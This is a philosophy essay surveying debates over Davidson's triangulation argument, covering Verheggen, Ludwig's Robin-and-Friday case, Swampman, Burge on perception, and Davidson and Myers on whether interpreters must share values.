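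Not every word needs its own dispute. Someone could mean table by "table" without ever having discussed a table with anyone, if other people had explained the word in terms she already understood. She could even invent a word, define it and never use it. But some of her words must have got their meaning from conversations about things in view, and Davidson wrote that her history must lead back to such conversations "directly or indirectly". One conversation would not be enough because, as Sultanescu puts it, people cannot give some of their words definite meanings without giving many others definite meanings at the same time.

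People can also go on thinking when they are alone. Montminy compares the Robinson Crusoe of the novel, who talked with people before his shipwreck, with a Robinson who has always been alone. Davidson would allow that the novel's Crusoe has thoughts, but not the lifelong solitary. Montminy thinks Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be capable of triangulating. If an informed visitor to the island could establish that the lifelong solitary's "banana" was a response to bananas, there seems to be no reason to deny that it already was one before the visitor came.

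On Verheggen's account, the solitary would start to mean something definite only through conversations with the visitor, so the visitor would not be discovering an existing meaning. Verheggen applies the same reasoning to the radical interpreter, who on many readings could just watch and listen. In 2019 she argued that a passive interpreter could hardly tell whether "Gavagai" was about the rabbit, its fur or its speed. The interpreter might assume that the speaker sorted things as she did, but she would need a reason to think so. It follows that having a language takes more than being interpretable, because somebody must have actually interpreted the speaker. Other commentators think that Davidson originally required only that an interpreter could succeed, and that he changed his mind when he began writing about triangulation. Verheggen replies that Davidson never said he had changed his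 mind.

### The charge of circularity

The two pickers can argue about the bush only if their words already have meanings. Verheggen holds that words get their meanings from arguments like this one, so her account seems circular.

Verheggen accepts that her account is circular but denies that this is a fault. A reductive account would explain meaning without using the notion of meaning, in terms such as sounds, movements and causes. She thinks no such account can succeed, because any regular connection between sounds and things leaves open which feature of the things matters. We have to describe speakers as taking the connection in a particular way, and in doing so we already describe them as meaning something. So she offers only a necessary condition for someone to mean table by "table", which is that the speaker has taken part in linguistic triangulation. She doesn't claim to give sufficient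 conditions, or to explain how a child or a species first acquires language.

Miller (2020), in *Verheggen on Davidson and Kripke on Rule-Following and Meaning*, questions what triangulation contributes to an account like this. According to Verheggen, he asks her to describe linguistic triangulation in enough detail to show that it is more than just whatever process ensures that speakers mean what they say they mean. She replies that her necessary condition cannot be trivial, since so many philosophers deny it.

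Sultanescu distinguishes her view from that of John McDowell and Barry Stroud. Like her, they think that meaning cannot be reduced to anything else, but they doubt we can say much more than that words mean what they do because we mean it by them. Philosophers call this view quietism. Verheggen goes further and holds that nobody could mean anything without a certain kind of history. In her dissertation, *Semantic Scepticism and the Possibility of Meaning*, Sultanescu defends the same middle course between reduction and quietism.

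A necessary condition can be informative even if we cannot state it without circularity. We can learn something about sales from the fact that every sale needs a buyer, although we can't explain what a buyer is without mentioning sales. But we need an independent reason to accept the condition. Nobody can describe a sale without a buyer, whereas people find it easy to imagine a solitaire with a map. So even after replying to the charge of circularity, Verheggen still has to show that the solitaire lacks something that the two pickers have. *Triangulation* objects that she has treated the pair as thinkers and refused to treat the solitaire as one. She answers that she grants thoughts to both at the start, and that only the pair turn out to be able to settle a dispute objectively.

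### Meaning as something speakers keep doing

Sultanescu and Verheggen have since used triangulation to answer a sceptical argument that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in 1982. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. By "plus" she may have meant addition, or she may have meant a different operation, which Kripke called "quus":

> *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

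Kripke's sceptic considers a person whose past sums all fit both addition and a rule that gives 5 for "68 plus 57". The sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125, and not 5, the right answer, and concludes that there is no such fact. This resembles the aspect problem, with sums in place of tables.

Sultanescu and Verheggen argue that any acceptable answer has to explain how people distinguish correct from incorrect uses of a word, and how they use words intelligently rather than like robots. They think Davidson's answer does both. In her reply to Miller, Verheggen adds that, for Davidson, to mean something by a word is to have a capacity to use it and to treat one's uses as correct or incorrect. He did not think of meaning as an object in the mind that contains all the right answers in advance. The sceptic can ask what makes this a capacity for addition rather than for quus. Verheggen would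 have to answer in terms of what the speaker means, as she does everywhere else, which would not satisfy a sceptic who wanted an answer in other terms.

Verheggen compares a word that someone has stopped using to a capacity that has lapsed, as when someone forgets how to ski. She goes further and says that if a speaker no longer wants to use "sunny" for sunny weather, the word stops meaning sunny for her. Miller's counterexample is a promise, which remains in force after the person who made it loses interest. Verheggen thinks the comparison fails because a promise binds us to someone else, while a speaker's commitment to using a word in a certain way lasts only as long as she keeps it up.

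Dorit Bar-On has questioned whether the break between creatures that merely react and people who argue is so sharp. As Verheggen summarises her view, animals and very young children can express simple thoughts to one another without language, in an "intermediate" kind of triangulation. These thoughts are more than reactions but do not yet have the structure of a sentence. If Bar-On is right, a creature could have some kind of thought before it could dispute anything, and Davidson was wrong to think that nothing intelligible lies between reacting and speaking.

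In *Triangulation and Ethics*, Fergestad (2026) treats triangulation as a continuing process. He follows Jeff Malpas, who argues that ongoing interaction between speakers and the world determines which thing they are talking about. Fergestad connects this with Davidson's late essay "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs", in which Davidson described how a listener starts with expectations about what a speaker's words will mean and, as the conversation goes on, adjusts them to what the speaker seems to mean on this occasion. For example, two people picking blackberries for jam might begin to call some red berries "ripe", which they would not have done if they were going to eat them straight away.

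Verheggen also thinks speakers have to go on using their words, but she denies that they keep creating the meanings. The jam-makers' change of usage is compatible with her view, because "ripe" could have had a definite meaning yesterday and have a slightly different one today. To show that content depends on continuing interaction, one would have to show that the word would lose its definite meaning without it, and revision during a conversation is not evidence of that.

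Fergestad also describes how the process starts. In earlier work, he and Bjørn Ramberg argued that a child does not pay attention to a table until the table plays some part in the child's life with other people. The child learns what to respond to, and how, because adults approve of some of its responses and correct others. They combined Davidson's account with that of Robert Brandom, who holds that a response has conceptual content only when people can ask for reasons for it and give it as a reason for something else. On Fergestad's account, approval and correction by adults are not enough to complete the process, because the child also has to take on the commitments it has learned to recognise.

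## Whether a second interpreter removes any ambiguity

Verheggen thinks that two people can settle what their words are about by arguing over things they both see, and that one person alone cannot. Ludwig tests this by imagining a solitary person who is as capable as possible and then giving her a companion.

### Robin and Friday

Ludwig imagines that sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island form, by a quantum fluke, an exact physical duplicate of you called Robin. She wakes up on the beach and behaves just as you would have if someone had carried you there in your sleep. She appears to build a shelter, light fires and carve a face on a coconut. When she goes back to a blackberry bush and finds it bare, she makes sounds like "Damn, I thought there were more berries here", and seems to add that she knows it is the same bush because it grows by a rock that looks like a duck's head. Later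 she arranges stones on the beach in the shape of the word HELP.

Ludwig writes "appears to" so as not to assume that Robin has thoughts. His description covers everything she does and would do, including what she would say to a rescuer.

The obvious way to interpret Robin is to treat her sounds as English and interpret her much as we would interpret you, with some adjustments because she has no past. If she utters the name of your oldest friend, for example, she may not be referring to anyone. Ludwig calls this sort of interpretation "Natural", and he thinks that in practice we could not find another that worked as well. But he grants, for the sake of argument, that a "Radical" interpretation also fits everything Robin does and would do, and that it differs so much from the Natural one that there is no fact about what she is thinking.

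Now suppose that a duplicate of your best friend, whom Ludwig calls Friday, appears on the other side of the island. Robin and Friday meet while looking for blackberries and become inseparable. One day they come to a bare bush. Robin says that they have picked from it before, and that she recognises the duck-shaped rock. Friday says she is mistaken, because the bush they picked from last week was next to a rock that looked like a rabbit. On Verheggen's view, disputes like this make definite thoughts possible. Ludwig argues that they can't make the difference:

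1. Before the two meet, a Natural interpretation fits each of them.
2. We can tell in advance that these interpretations will mesh, so that the conversation makes sense when they do meet.
3. If a Radical interpretation fits Robin alone, a corresponding one fits Friday alone.
4. The two Radical interpretations should mesh as well.
5. So both kinds of interpretation fit the pair, and meeting has not settled which is right.

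If Robin's behaviour in her surroundings was enough to settle what she thinks, she didn't need Friday. If it wasn't, adding Friday doesn't help, and we have to give up the assumption that anything of this sort determines what people think. Ludwig doesn't construct a Radical interpretation, and he puts the fourth step as a question. He allows that a deviant interpretation may be harder to find for two people than for one, but he doesn't see how anyone could prove that none exists.

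### Swapping two bushes

A small example shows how deviant interpretations can mesh. Call the bush by the duck-shaped rock *d* and the bush by the rabbit-shaped rock *r*, and suppose Robin and Friday have named them "Duck" and "Rabbit". Let σ be a rule that swaps the two bushes and leaves everything else alone:

> σ(*d*) = *r*, σ(*r*) = *d*, and σ(*x*) = *x* for anything else

On the Natural interpretation, "Duck" names *d*, and "bare" applies to whatever is bare. On the Radical interpretation, "Duck" names *r*, and "bare" applies to a thing *x* exactly when σ(*x*) is bare. We reinterpret every other name and description in the same way. The changes cancel out, because swapping the bushes twice brings us back to where we started:

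"Duck is bare" is true on the Radical interpretation if and only if σ(σ(*d*)) is bare, that is, if and only if *d* is bare.

Suppose that Robin and Friday picked from *d* last week, and that *d* is now bare.

| Sentence | Who accepts it | Natural interpretation | Radical interpretation | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Duck is bare" | Both | *d* is bare | The bush that σ pairs with *r* is bare | Yes |
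| "We picked from Duck last week" | Robin | They picked from *d* | They picked from the bush that σ pairs with *r* | Yes |
| "We picked from Rabbit last week" | Friday | They picked from *r* | They picked from the bush that σ pairs with *d* | No |

Robin and Friday agree and disagree about the same sentences on both interpretations, and the same person is right in any given disagreement. If Friday later says "You were right about Duck", he takes back the same sentence on both. They could argue for years without saying anything that fits only one interpretation.

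Someone who holds that words are about their typical causes can reject this Radical interpretation. When Robin stands in front of *d* and says "Duck", *d* prompts her to speak, yet on the Radical interpretation she is talking about the other bush. But they could have rejected it for the same reason before she met Friday.

Montminy adapts an idea of Quine's to build a reinterpretation that is harder to reject in this way. He supposes that "banana" refers to stimulations originating from a banana (SOBs) and that "ripe" means "originating from a ripe thing". He defines an SOB as any stimulation of the senses that a banana is disposed to produce, so there is an SOB exactly when there is a banana. Such a stimulation does help cause someone to say "banana". The speaker can't rule out this reinterpretation by saying that he and Friday are both reacting to a common cause, because we can reinterpret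 the words "common cause" too.

Choosing between these two schemes doesn't change whether any sentence is true, and Davidson thought indeterminacy of that kind was harmless. Verheggen's argument needs a case where the choice between interpretations matters. Suppose "Duck" names either one particular plant or whichever plant is growing beside the duck-shaped rock. Only one plant has ever grown there, so the choice makes no difference to who is right in Robin and Friday's quarrels. If a storm washed that plant away and another grew in its place, "Duck" would name the old plant on the first interpretation and the new one on the second.

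If Robin then said "Duck has gone" and Friday agreed, we would have reason to think that they had meant the particular plant. But Ludwig counts what Robin would say in such a situation among the facts about her when she is alone. If those facts can settle what "Duck" names, she doesn't need Friday. If they can't, because she might be misapplying her word, Friday's agreement doesn't help, since he might be misapplying his word too.

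If Robin used "Duck" for the particular plant and Friday used it for the plant by the rock, they would misunderstand each other after the storm. An interpreter who saw them agree easily would therefore have some reason to reject that combination. But she would still have to choose between two combinations in which both speakers use the name in the same way.

Robin and Friday might also have started with no settled tendency to use the name either way after a storm, and acquired one by talking about it. The conversation would then have narrowed what "Duck" is about by giving them that tendency. This causal narrowing doesn't show that a creature with the same settled tendency but no partner would mean nothing.

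### Verheggen's reply

Verheggen thinks Ludwig has misunderstood the project. He asks what a neutral observer could find in the pair's behaviour that is missing from the solitaire's. She answers that we can't describe how words get their meaning "from a purely detached third-person point of view", only from the standpoint of people who already talk to each other. She also thinks Ludwig begs the question by imagining a Robin who speaks what sounds like English, without explaining how Robin could have acquired a language.

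On her view, an observer who only watched could interpret neither the solitaire nor the pair, because solving the aspect problem requires talking with the speakers. So she can accept that two interpretations fit all the observer's evidence and still deny that the pair's thoughts are indeterminate. She adds in a footnote that this limit concerns only what we can know. Robin and Friday "may well have a language", but we couldn't find out what it was without joining in.

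This protects the pair from Ludwig's argument, but it weakens Verheggen's case against the solitaire. If an outsider's failure to interpret Robin and Friday doesn't show that they have no language, then an outsider's failure to interpret Robin alone doesn't show that she has none. Verheggen then has to rely entirely on her other claim, that a solitaire can't objectively distinguish being right from seeming right.

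Ludwig also points out that he is asking only for supervenience, not for a reduction of thought to behaviour. Supervenience means that there can be no difference in thought without some difference in the underlying facts, and Davidson explicitly accepted it. Verheggen can name a difference, since the pair have talked to each other and the solitaire has talked to nobody. But she still has to explain why that difference matters, and it is hard to see how she could if we must already regard the pair as thinkers to understand the explanation.

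The blog essay *Triangulation* supports this point with the case of two former solitaires who communicate only in writing. They produce the same maps, diaries and competing theories that each had drawn up alone. They take turns setting out the merits of each theory, without disputing anything. If this counts as triangulation, it's unclear what they have gained, since a careful solitaire could have gone through the same theories in the same way. If it doesn't count, Verheggen needs to explain why a quarrel is better than a patient discussion.

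### Finding a mistake without a partner

Ludwig and Montminy both argue that a creature could learn about error on its own. In an example from Ludwig, someone sees what he takes to be a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later he is closer and sees only a small, withered tree. Both beliefs could be true, since they are about different times, but he also believes that trees don't take root in minutes and that men don't turn into trees. To be consistent he has to give up a belief, and the simplest one to give up is that there was a man. Ludwig notes that he could do this without having the concept of belief. If he does have the concept, he now has a use for the idea that one of his beliefs was false.

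Here the earlier and later views of the hillside do the work that Davidson gave to two people's views of one thing. Montminy describes three ways a solitary Robinson might come to the same idea:

- He sees a stick half under water that looks bent, and later sees from another angle that it is straight.
- He has always found that stones sink in the pond. One day he throws a stone and it bounces, because the pond has frozen.
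- He sees a distant horse that seems to have three legs, and imagines how it would look from somewhere else.

A solitaire who decides that the ice on a pond will hold her weight may walk onto it and fall through, which counts against Verheggen's claim that whatever a solitaire concludes will seem right to her. Ludwig makes the general point in an aside, when he asks whether wrong decisions don't have consequences that will often show them to be wrong. A companion might have agreed with her about the ice, and they would both have been wrong.

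Verheggen can reply that the fall reveals a false belief only if the solitaire already had a belief with definite content. But two people who disagree about the ice also need thoughts with definite content. If the solitaire and the pair both start with such thoughts, the solitaire can discover that some of hers are false. If neither starts with them, the pair must have acquired them somehow, and Ludwig asks how.

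Davidson also argued from surprise. He thought that anyone who has beliefs can be surprised, and that to be surprised is to realise that one's earlier belief was false. He concluded that a believer needs the concept of a false belief. Montminy answers that there is a simpler kind of surprise, in which a creature is startled and changes its belief. An empty bowl could surprise a dog in this way without the dog having any view about its own beliefs. Montminy thinks the claim that every believer can be surprised is plausible only for this simpler kind, which doesn't require the concept of objectivity.

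### Finding the same things similar

In practice nobody would take "Duck" to name the bush by the other rock. Ludwig thinks this is because we assume the person we are interpreting groups things as we do. Without that assumption, we could describe the cause of a response as "A or B or C", for any list of things that happened to produce it. A child who called a packing crate a table might then be right, because the child's word might mean "table or packing crate".

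The assumption that others find the same things similar as we do is well supported for human beings, but Ludwig stresses that the support is empirical. The idea of a thinker doesn't guarantee that every thinker will do so. Many animals sort their surroundings by smells and sounds that people barely notice, and species differ in the colours they can tell apart. Creatures that evolved where visible light was useless, or that could track changes in magnetic fields, might pick out quite different objects.

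Robin and Friday understand each other quickly because both are built like human beings and sort things in the same way. Robin was built like that before she met Friday, so her way of sorting things did not come from him. If two creatures sorted things very differently, conversation might reveal some of the mismatches, but each would have to interpret the other's corrections in its own terms. They could also miss a difference for a long time if nothing they encountered revealed it.

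Ludwig's objection that Davidson cannot appeal to what strikes people as similar has less force against Verheggen, because she also denies that we can understand meaning from a detached standpoint and regards that denial as part of Davidson's view. She would add, as she did in 2019, that we must still ask how the interpreter herself came to sort things into definite kinds. If the interpreter was born that way, a solitaire could have been too. If she came to do it by talking with other people, we can ask the same question about them.

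### Interpretable or interpreted

Anyone who landed on Robin's island could converse with her fluently, so she is interpretable. Whether she has thoughts before anyone arrives depends on whether being interpretable is enough for thought.

In *First Person Authority*, Davidson imagined two people with unrelated languages who are left alone to learn to communicate. One speaks while the other tries to understand. Davidson wrote that the best the speaker can do is to be interpretable, by using a limited supply of sounds consistently for things he believes his hearer can see. This suggests that being interpretable is what matters, although both people had learned a language before they met.

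His later essay "Knowing One's Own Mind" suggests the opposite. In it, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house, seems to greet his friends in English and appears to write articles on radical interpretation, and no one can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman could not recognise the friends, because he had never met them, and that he meant nothing by the word "house", because he had not learned it in a setting that could give it a meaning. Davidson didn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

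Verheggen points out that Swampman is clearly interpretable, so Davidson can't have thought that being interpretable was enough for having a language. That seems right as a reading of Davidson, but the example doesn't show that Swampman needs a partner. He has never talked to anyone, but he has never seen a house either. In a footnote that doesn't mention other people, Davidson added that an object created accidentally or artificially could think, and that Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history" connecting him with things in the world.

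To test whether a partner is necessary, we need a creature that has dealt with things for a long time but never with people. Robin is such a creature once she has lived on the island for a while. Montminy distinguishes two conditions she might have to meet. The weaker is that a thinker must be able to triangulate. The stronger, which he attributes to Davidson, is that a thinker must also have triangulated before.

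| | Has dealt with things | Has dealt with people | Meets the stronger condition | Meets the weaker condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman on his first day | No | No | No | Yes |
| Robin after a year alone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The Robinson Crusoe of the novel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who accepts the weaker condition can still say that Swampman has no thoughts on his first day. Montminy suggests that a thinker might also need a history of interacting with its surroundings. In that case Robin would soon have thoughts, with or without a visitor.

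Montminy supports the weaker condition because he sees no reason to deny that the lifelong solitary's word "banana" was already about bananas before a visitor came. He draws an analogy with the word "red". Perhaps a surface is red only if normal observers would judge it red, but it can be red without anyone having looked at it.

A defender of Davidson could say that meeting a visitor teaches a solitary person the difference between being right and seeming right. That may well be true of an ordinary person, since children learn a great deal from being corrected. But Ludwig's Robin already has every ability that you acquired from other people, and she would say "I was wrong about that" whenever you would. Meeting Friday therefore can't teach her the difference, so on Davidson's view the meeting must matter simply because it took place.

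History can matter in this way, as it does for mosquito bites and, in Putnam's thought experiment, for the word "water". In Putnam's case, the history connects the word with one liquid and not another. Robin's dealings with blackberries similarly connect her word "blackberry" with blackberries, but it is less clear what a conversation with Friday would add.

Davidson's original reason for requiring interpretability was that meaning is public. Ludwig agrees that speakers couldn't communicate if their meanings were hidden from everyone. But he thinks language is a tool for communicating and need only work in the circumstances where people use it. It doesn't follow that any interpreter could understand any speaker anywhere, let alone that someone must already have understood her. He suggests that Davidson could keep almost everything he wanted if he required thinkers to be able to speak to others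 and interpret them, and dropped only the claim that they must have done so. Verheggen rejects this because she thinks Ludwig has not explained how Robin solved the aspect problem, or why Robin didn't need to.

### Burge on perception in animals and infants

Tyler Burge's objection to Davidson concerns creatures that have never spoken, unlike Robin, who is a copy of an adult who can speak. In *Origins of perception*, Burge argues that perceptual states have their own conditions of accuracy, which distinguishes them from states that merely register information. An animal that sees something as round is right or wrong depending on the thing's shape, and it doesn't need a language, a partner or any idea that it might be mistaken.

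Burge set out the full theory in his book *Origins of Objectivity*. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he starts from a version of the distance problem. The same pattern of light on the retina could have come from many different objects. For example, a small thing nearby and a large thing far away can produce images of the same size. The visual system still arrives at one result, through automatic processes that the animal neither performs deliberately nor knows about. These processes follow principles without representing them, much as the solar system follows Kepler's laws.

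Burge thinks that what psychologists call constancies, which are capacities to track an object's properties through large changes in stimulation, are enough for perception. He also conjectures that nothing can perceive without them. An animal with size constancy can see an approaching object as staying the same size while the object's image on the retina grows. With colour constancy, it can see a leaf as the same green in sun and in shade. To determine which of the possible causes of the stimulation an animal perceives, scientists also consider what matters to its basic activities, such as eating, finding its way, mating and escaping danger.

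Burge denies that perceptual accuracy is just biological success. An animal might do better if its system for detecting predators went off too often, because the extra running would make it stronger. It would then benefit from misperceiving its surroundings. So Burge thinks perception has a standard of correctness that does not depend on usefulness or on anyone's agreement.

Burge thinks Davidson and several other philosophers demanded far too much of perceivers by requiring any creature that represents the world to have general intellectual abilities. They therefore had to deny that children and animals perceive the things around them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that theories which attribute representations are useful for many animals, such as a jumping spider scanning its surroundings.

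Davidson had already answered part of this. In *Externalisms*, he said that the form of externalism he found most defensible was one Burge had defended, on which the content of perception depends on its causes. Davidson had long held this view himself, but he thought Burge's version left something out if it was meant to explain objectivity. A Davidsonian can say that an animal's perception may be accurate or inaccurate even if the animal has no idea that how things are can differ from how they seem. Burge would accept that description but deny that the animal needs the idea.

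A Davidsonian could also use Montminy's argument that constancy doesn't exclude stimulations as the cause. Many different patterns of light make someone say "This is a banana", but we can list them all and say that the person is responding to a pattern on the list. Burge has a good answer, which is that psychologists explain how an animal gets size or colour right by referring to the object's size or colour. The list gives no such explanation, and we wouldn't know what belonged on it without referring to the banana.

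The most promising reply is that Burge and Davidson discussed different things. Verheggen says Davidson was concerned only with thoughts that have propositional content, the kind we express with a whole sentence. Burge says perception is not propositional and does not require concepts. An animal may see a cat as having a certain shape without being able to think that cats are mammals. So animals could perceive the world accurately even if only creatures that have talked with others can have thoughts about it.

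Burge's theory still weakens the argument for that conclusion. Verheggen reasoned that the speaker must help to single out one feature of the cause because nothing else could do so. If Burge is right, vision separates an object's shape from its colour before anyone speaks. But he thinks each sense represents only a small range of properties, and that representing something as a piano or a tea cup takes further capacities. A child may see both a table's shape and its brownness, and we would still need to know which, if either, the child means by "table".

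## Extending the argument from beliefs to desires and goals

The tables, rabbits and blackberry bushes in the triangulation argument are in view when people talk about them, but people often want things that are absent. A farmer who wants rain during a drought has no rain to point to. If two people settle what a word is about by responding to the same thing at the same time, it is unclear how they could settle what a desire is about.

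Davidson thought the same approach worked for desires. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he called wanting, preferring, cherishing and judging something to be right "evaluations". Many philosophers call states that favour something "pro-attitudes", which would include an AI system's goals.

### Matching values by their causes

If rain regularly prompts a speaker to accept a sentence, an interpreter who relies on charity takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), Davidson claimed that the interpreter finds out what the speaker values in the same way, because "the objects of your beliefs and values are what cause them". She looks for things that affect them both, and assumes that those things give the speaker desires basically similar to the ones they give her. Davidson did not expect the two to agree about everything, but he thought they could make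 sense of their disagreements only if they shared many other values.

Two years later, in "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values", he asked how anyone can tell which of two people wants something more. If two buyers want the same house, the owner can work out how each ranks it against other things, but she seems to need a further rule to put both rankings on one scale. Davidson argued that she had already used her own values to work out what the buyers wanted. She had to presume that similar causes lead to similar evaluations in them and in her. Other evidence often overrides this presumption in particular cases, but he held that nobody could interpret another person correctly without it.

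"The Objectivity of Values" (1995) applied the idea to moral judgements. Davidson thought it was confused to ask where in the world values are, since weights and colours aren't anywhere either. He argued that what matters is whether the "attitude-causing properties" of things are systematically related to the attitudes they cause. Red things tend to make people believe that they are red, and precious things tend to make people prize them. If two people disagree about whether an act was wrong, they must have the same act, and the same aspects of it, in mind. He thought that whatever shows this will also reveal shared standards by which one of them is right. An interpreter who can't trace a disagreement to ignorance or confusion should suspect that she has misunderstood someone.

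### Recovering belief, desire and meaning together

Davidson also had a more exact account of how an interpreter could discover desires. It starts from the fact that choices depend on both desires and beliefs. In his example, a climber wants to see into the next valley. One mountain is easy but may not give her the view, and the other is hard but certainly will. Suppose the easy climb with the view is worth 2 to her, the hard climb 1, and the easy climb without the view 0. If she thinks the chance of a view from the easy mountain is *p*, that climb is worth 2*p* to her, so she should choose it if *p* is more than a half. An observer who knows what the outcomes are worth to her can therefore learn something about her beliefs from her choice.

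The philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown how to work out the values and the probabilities from a person's choices between gambles. But an experimenter who offers someone a gamble assumes that the person understands the offer as the experimenter does. Davidson also wanted to discover what people's words mean, so he couldn't assume this. His "unified theory" starts from simpler evidence, a speaker's preference for one sentence being true rather than another. An interpreter could know this preference without knowing what either sentence means.

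To get from these preferences to degrees of belief, Davidson used a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a sentence measures how welcome it would be to learn that the sentence is true. "It will snow tomorrow or it won't" has a desirability of 0, because it is no news to anyone. The probability that someone gives to a sentence *s* then depends on the desirability of *s* and of its negation:

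> prob(*s*) = −des(not-*s*) / (des(*s*) − des(not-*s*))

Davidson imagined being equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. Both pieces of news might have a desirability of 99. Losing something one was counting on is much worse than missing a windfall, so learning that there will be a war might have a desirability of −9,801, and learning that he won't find a quarter only −1. The formula then gives a probability of 0.99 that there will be no war and 0.01 that he will find a quarter.

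To use the formula, the interpreter has to recognise which of the speaker's sentences negate which others. Davidson showed that preferences could reveal this too. A sentence and its negation can't both be better news than a sentence that is bound to be true, since one of them has to be false. He used this to describe a pattern of preferences that would show that an expression joining two sentences means "not both". Once the interpreter has identified that expression, she can define "not", "and" and "or", because "not both *s* and *s*" means "not *s*".

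She can now measure how confident the speaker is in each sentence and watch what changes his confidence. If he is nearly certain of a sentence in a downpour and less certain when he can't see the rain clearly, the sentence probably means that it is raining. If he becomes more confident of it whenever he accepts another sentence, that other sentence may be about a sign of rain, such as a patter on the roof. She already knew which sentences he wanted to be true, so once she understands them, she knows what he wants. Davidson wanted to show that such evidence could be enough, without suggesting that anyone learns a language this way.

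In this procedure, the interpreter learns what "It is raining" means from the weather that makes the speaker believe it. If he would rather have that sentence true than false, she concludes that he wants rain, whatever made him want it. So the unified theory can give desires content without requiring that their objects cause them.

### Desires for what does not exist yet

That claim is the easiest part of Davidson's view to attack. Ludwig points out that beliefs are supposed to match the world, so an interpreter can expect people to accept "The moon is full" when the moon is full. But people act on desires to make the world match them, so the interpreter has to find desires indirectly, by asking which ones would make sense of what someone does, given the person's beliefs.

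Jeffrey's theory makes the difficulty worse for Davidson. Davidson accepted that the more certain people are of something, the less they desire it, and that nobody can desire what they already know to be true. On this view, a farmer who sees that it is raining may be glad of the rain but no longer wants it to rain. The rain that causes his belief that it is raining also ends his desire for rain. An interpreter who looked for the weather that accompanied this desire would therefore find drought rather than rain.

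Some desires do have a cause that other people can observe. In an essay from 2000, Davidson noted that a sudden loud noise can make someone believe that there is a noise and also want it to stop. The noise causes both the belief and the desire, but the person wants quiet, and quiet didn't cause the desire. Similarly, the house may cause both buyers' desires, but each buyer wants to own it himself, and they can't both get what they want.

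The cause may be an earlier example of what someone wants. A person who wants blackberries has usually eaten some. But Davidson also discussed wanting poverty to be eradicated, and nobody has seen a world without poverty. We can understand that desire because we know what "poverty" and "eradicated" mean, and we could have learned those meanings without having any such desire.

Ludwig concludes that Davidson has no direct argument that people must share values. Before we can say that two people want different things, we need to know what each of them wants. That may require them to share many beliefs, but it doesn't obviously require them to share any desires. For example, two neighbours who agree on every fact about a tree can still disagree about whether to cut it down.

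### Beliefs about reasons

Myers tries to rescue Davidson's conclusion by appealing to normative beliefs. Myers (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, restates and defends the account of pro-attitudes in his half of the 2016 book. Normative beliefs are beliefs about what one has reason to do, such as the belief that a stranger's pain is a reason to help him. They can be right or wrong, like any other belief, so Myers thinks triangulation can fix their content. If desires respond to normative beliefs, triangulation will then help to fix the content of desires too.

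Most readers have taken Davidson to follow David Hume, who held that beliefs guide action but only desires set its ends. Myers accepts the Humean idea that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But he rejects the idea usually paired with it, that a desire is merely a disposition to do whatever one thinks will bring about a certain result. He thinks a person's desires, as a system, aim to get normative matters right. Sultanescu notes that individual desires can still get them wrong on this view. In an early essay, Davidson described a man who might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing it worth doing.

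Two people can triangulate on reasons only if there is something they can both respond to. Myers therefore holds that some properties are normative and also have effects. On this view, an act's being wrong could help cause people to believe that it is wrong. Physical facts determine which things have such properties, though we can't define the properties in physical terms. Myers points out that Davidson said much the same about mental states. He admits that it is hard to see how one property could be both truly normative and a cause. But he thinks the view has a large benefit, because if such properties fix the contents of our normative beliefs, we can presume that our considered judgements about reasons are true.

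Even if people have independent normative beliefs, Ludwig doubts that they need to triangulate on goodness or wrongness to have them. Suppose someone sees a bully sticking pins into people and judges it wrong. She is responding to the pinpricks and the harm, and applying a principle against harming people needlessly. Ludwig suggests that we could recognise another group's concept of wrongness by how it guides their behaviour, even if they applied it to quite different acts than we do.

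Ludwig also imagines a group of sociopaths who retire to an island. Their children are sociopaths too, and over generations the group loses most of our moral vocabulary. He thinks visitors could interpret the islanders without great difficulty and would find that they shared our standards of prudence and evidence but few of our other values. This is a more serious problem for Myers than for Davidson's claim that people who understand each other share *some* values. The islanders would presumably still want food and shelter, and those desires count as evaluations in Davidson's wide sense. But they could want the same food as the visitors without sharing their beliefs about how people should treat each other.

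### The chess player

Myers's main example is a woman who wants to win at chess. If her desire were a disposition to do whatever she thought would help her win, it would dispose her to seek out weak opponents or unnerve strong ones. Myers thinks the woman may have no such disposition. She may believe that the only reason to try to win is that it would develop certain skills, and that beating a rattled opponent would not develop them. In that case, her belief about her reasons shapes what her desire disposes her to do.

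Ludwig agrees that the simple account of desire is wrong but doubts that any modern follower of Hume would defend it. People have many desires, and these compete. In decision theory, an action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely the agent thinks it is:

> EV(*a*) = *P*(*O*₁)*V*(*O*₁) + *P*(*O*₂)*V*(*O*₂) + …

A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a chess player values winning at 10 and improving her skill at 6. She thinks unnerving her opponent would make her more likely to win but would teach her very little.

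| | Chance of winning | Chance of improving | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair play | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.8 |
| Unnerving play | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.6 |

The chess player plays fair, as she would on Myers's account, and we have mentioned only what she wants and how likely she thinks it is. If she says that skill at chess is good, the follower of Hume whom Ludwig describes takes her to be expressing a desire for it. Ludwig adds that she has no disposition to unnerve her opponent, because in his view people are disposed to act only once they have formed an intention.

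Myers answers that the same problem remains, because even if the player has no disposition to play unfairly, Ludwig still has to say that she is disposed to see something in favour of it. In the table, 7 of the 7.6 points for unnerving play come from the chance of winning. But a woman who cares about winning only as a way to improve her skill may see no value in a win that teaches her nothing. And if improving were worth less than about 2.9 to her, unnerving play would come out ahead in the table, whereas Myers's player would not be tempted by it.

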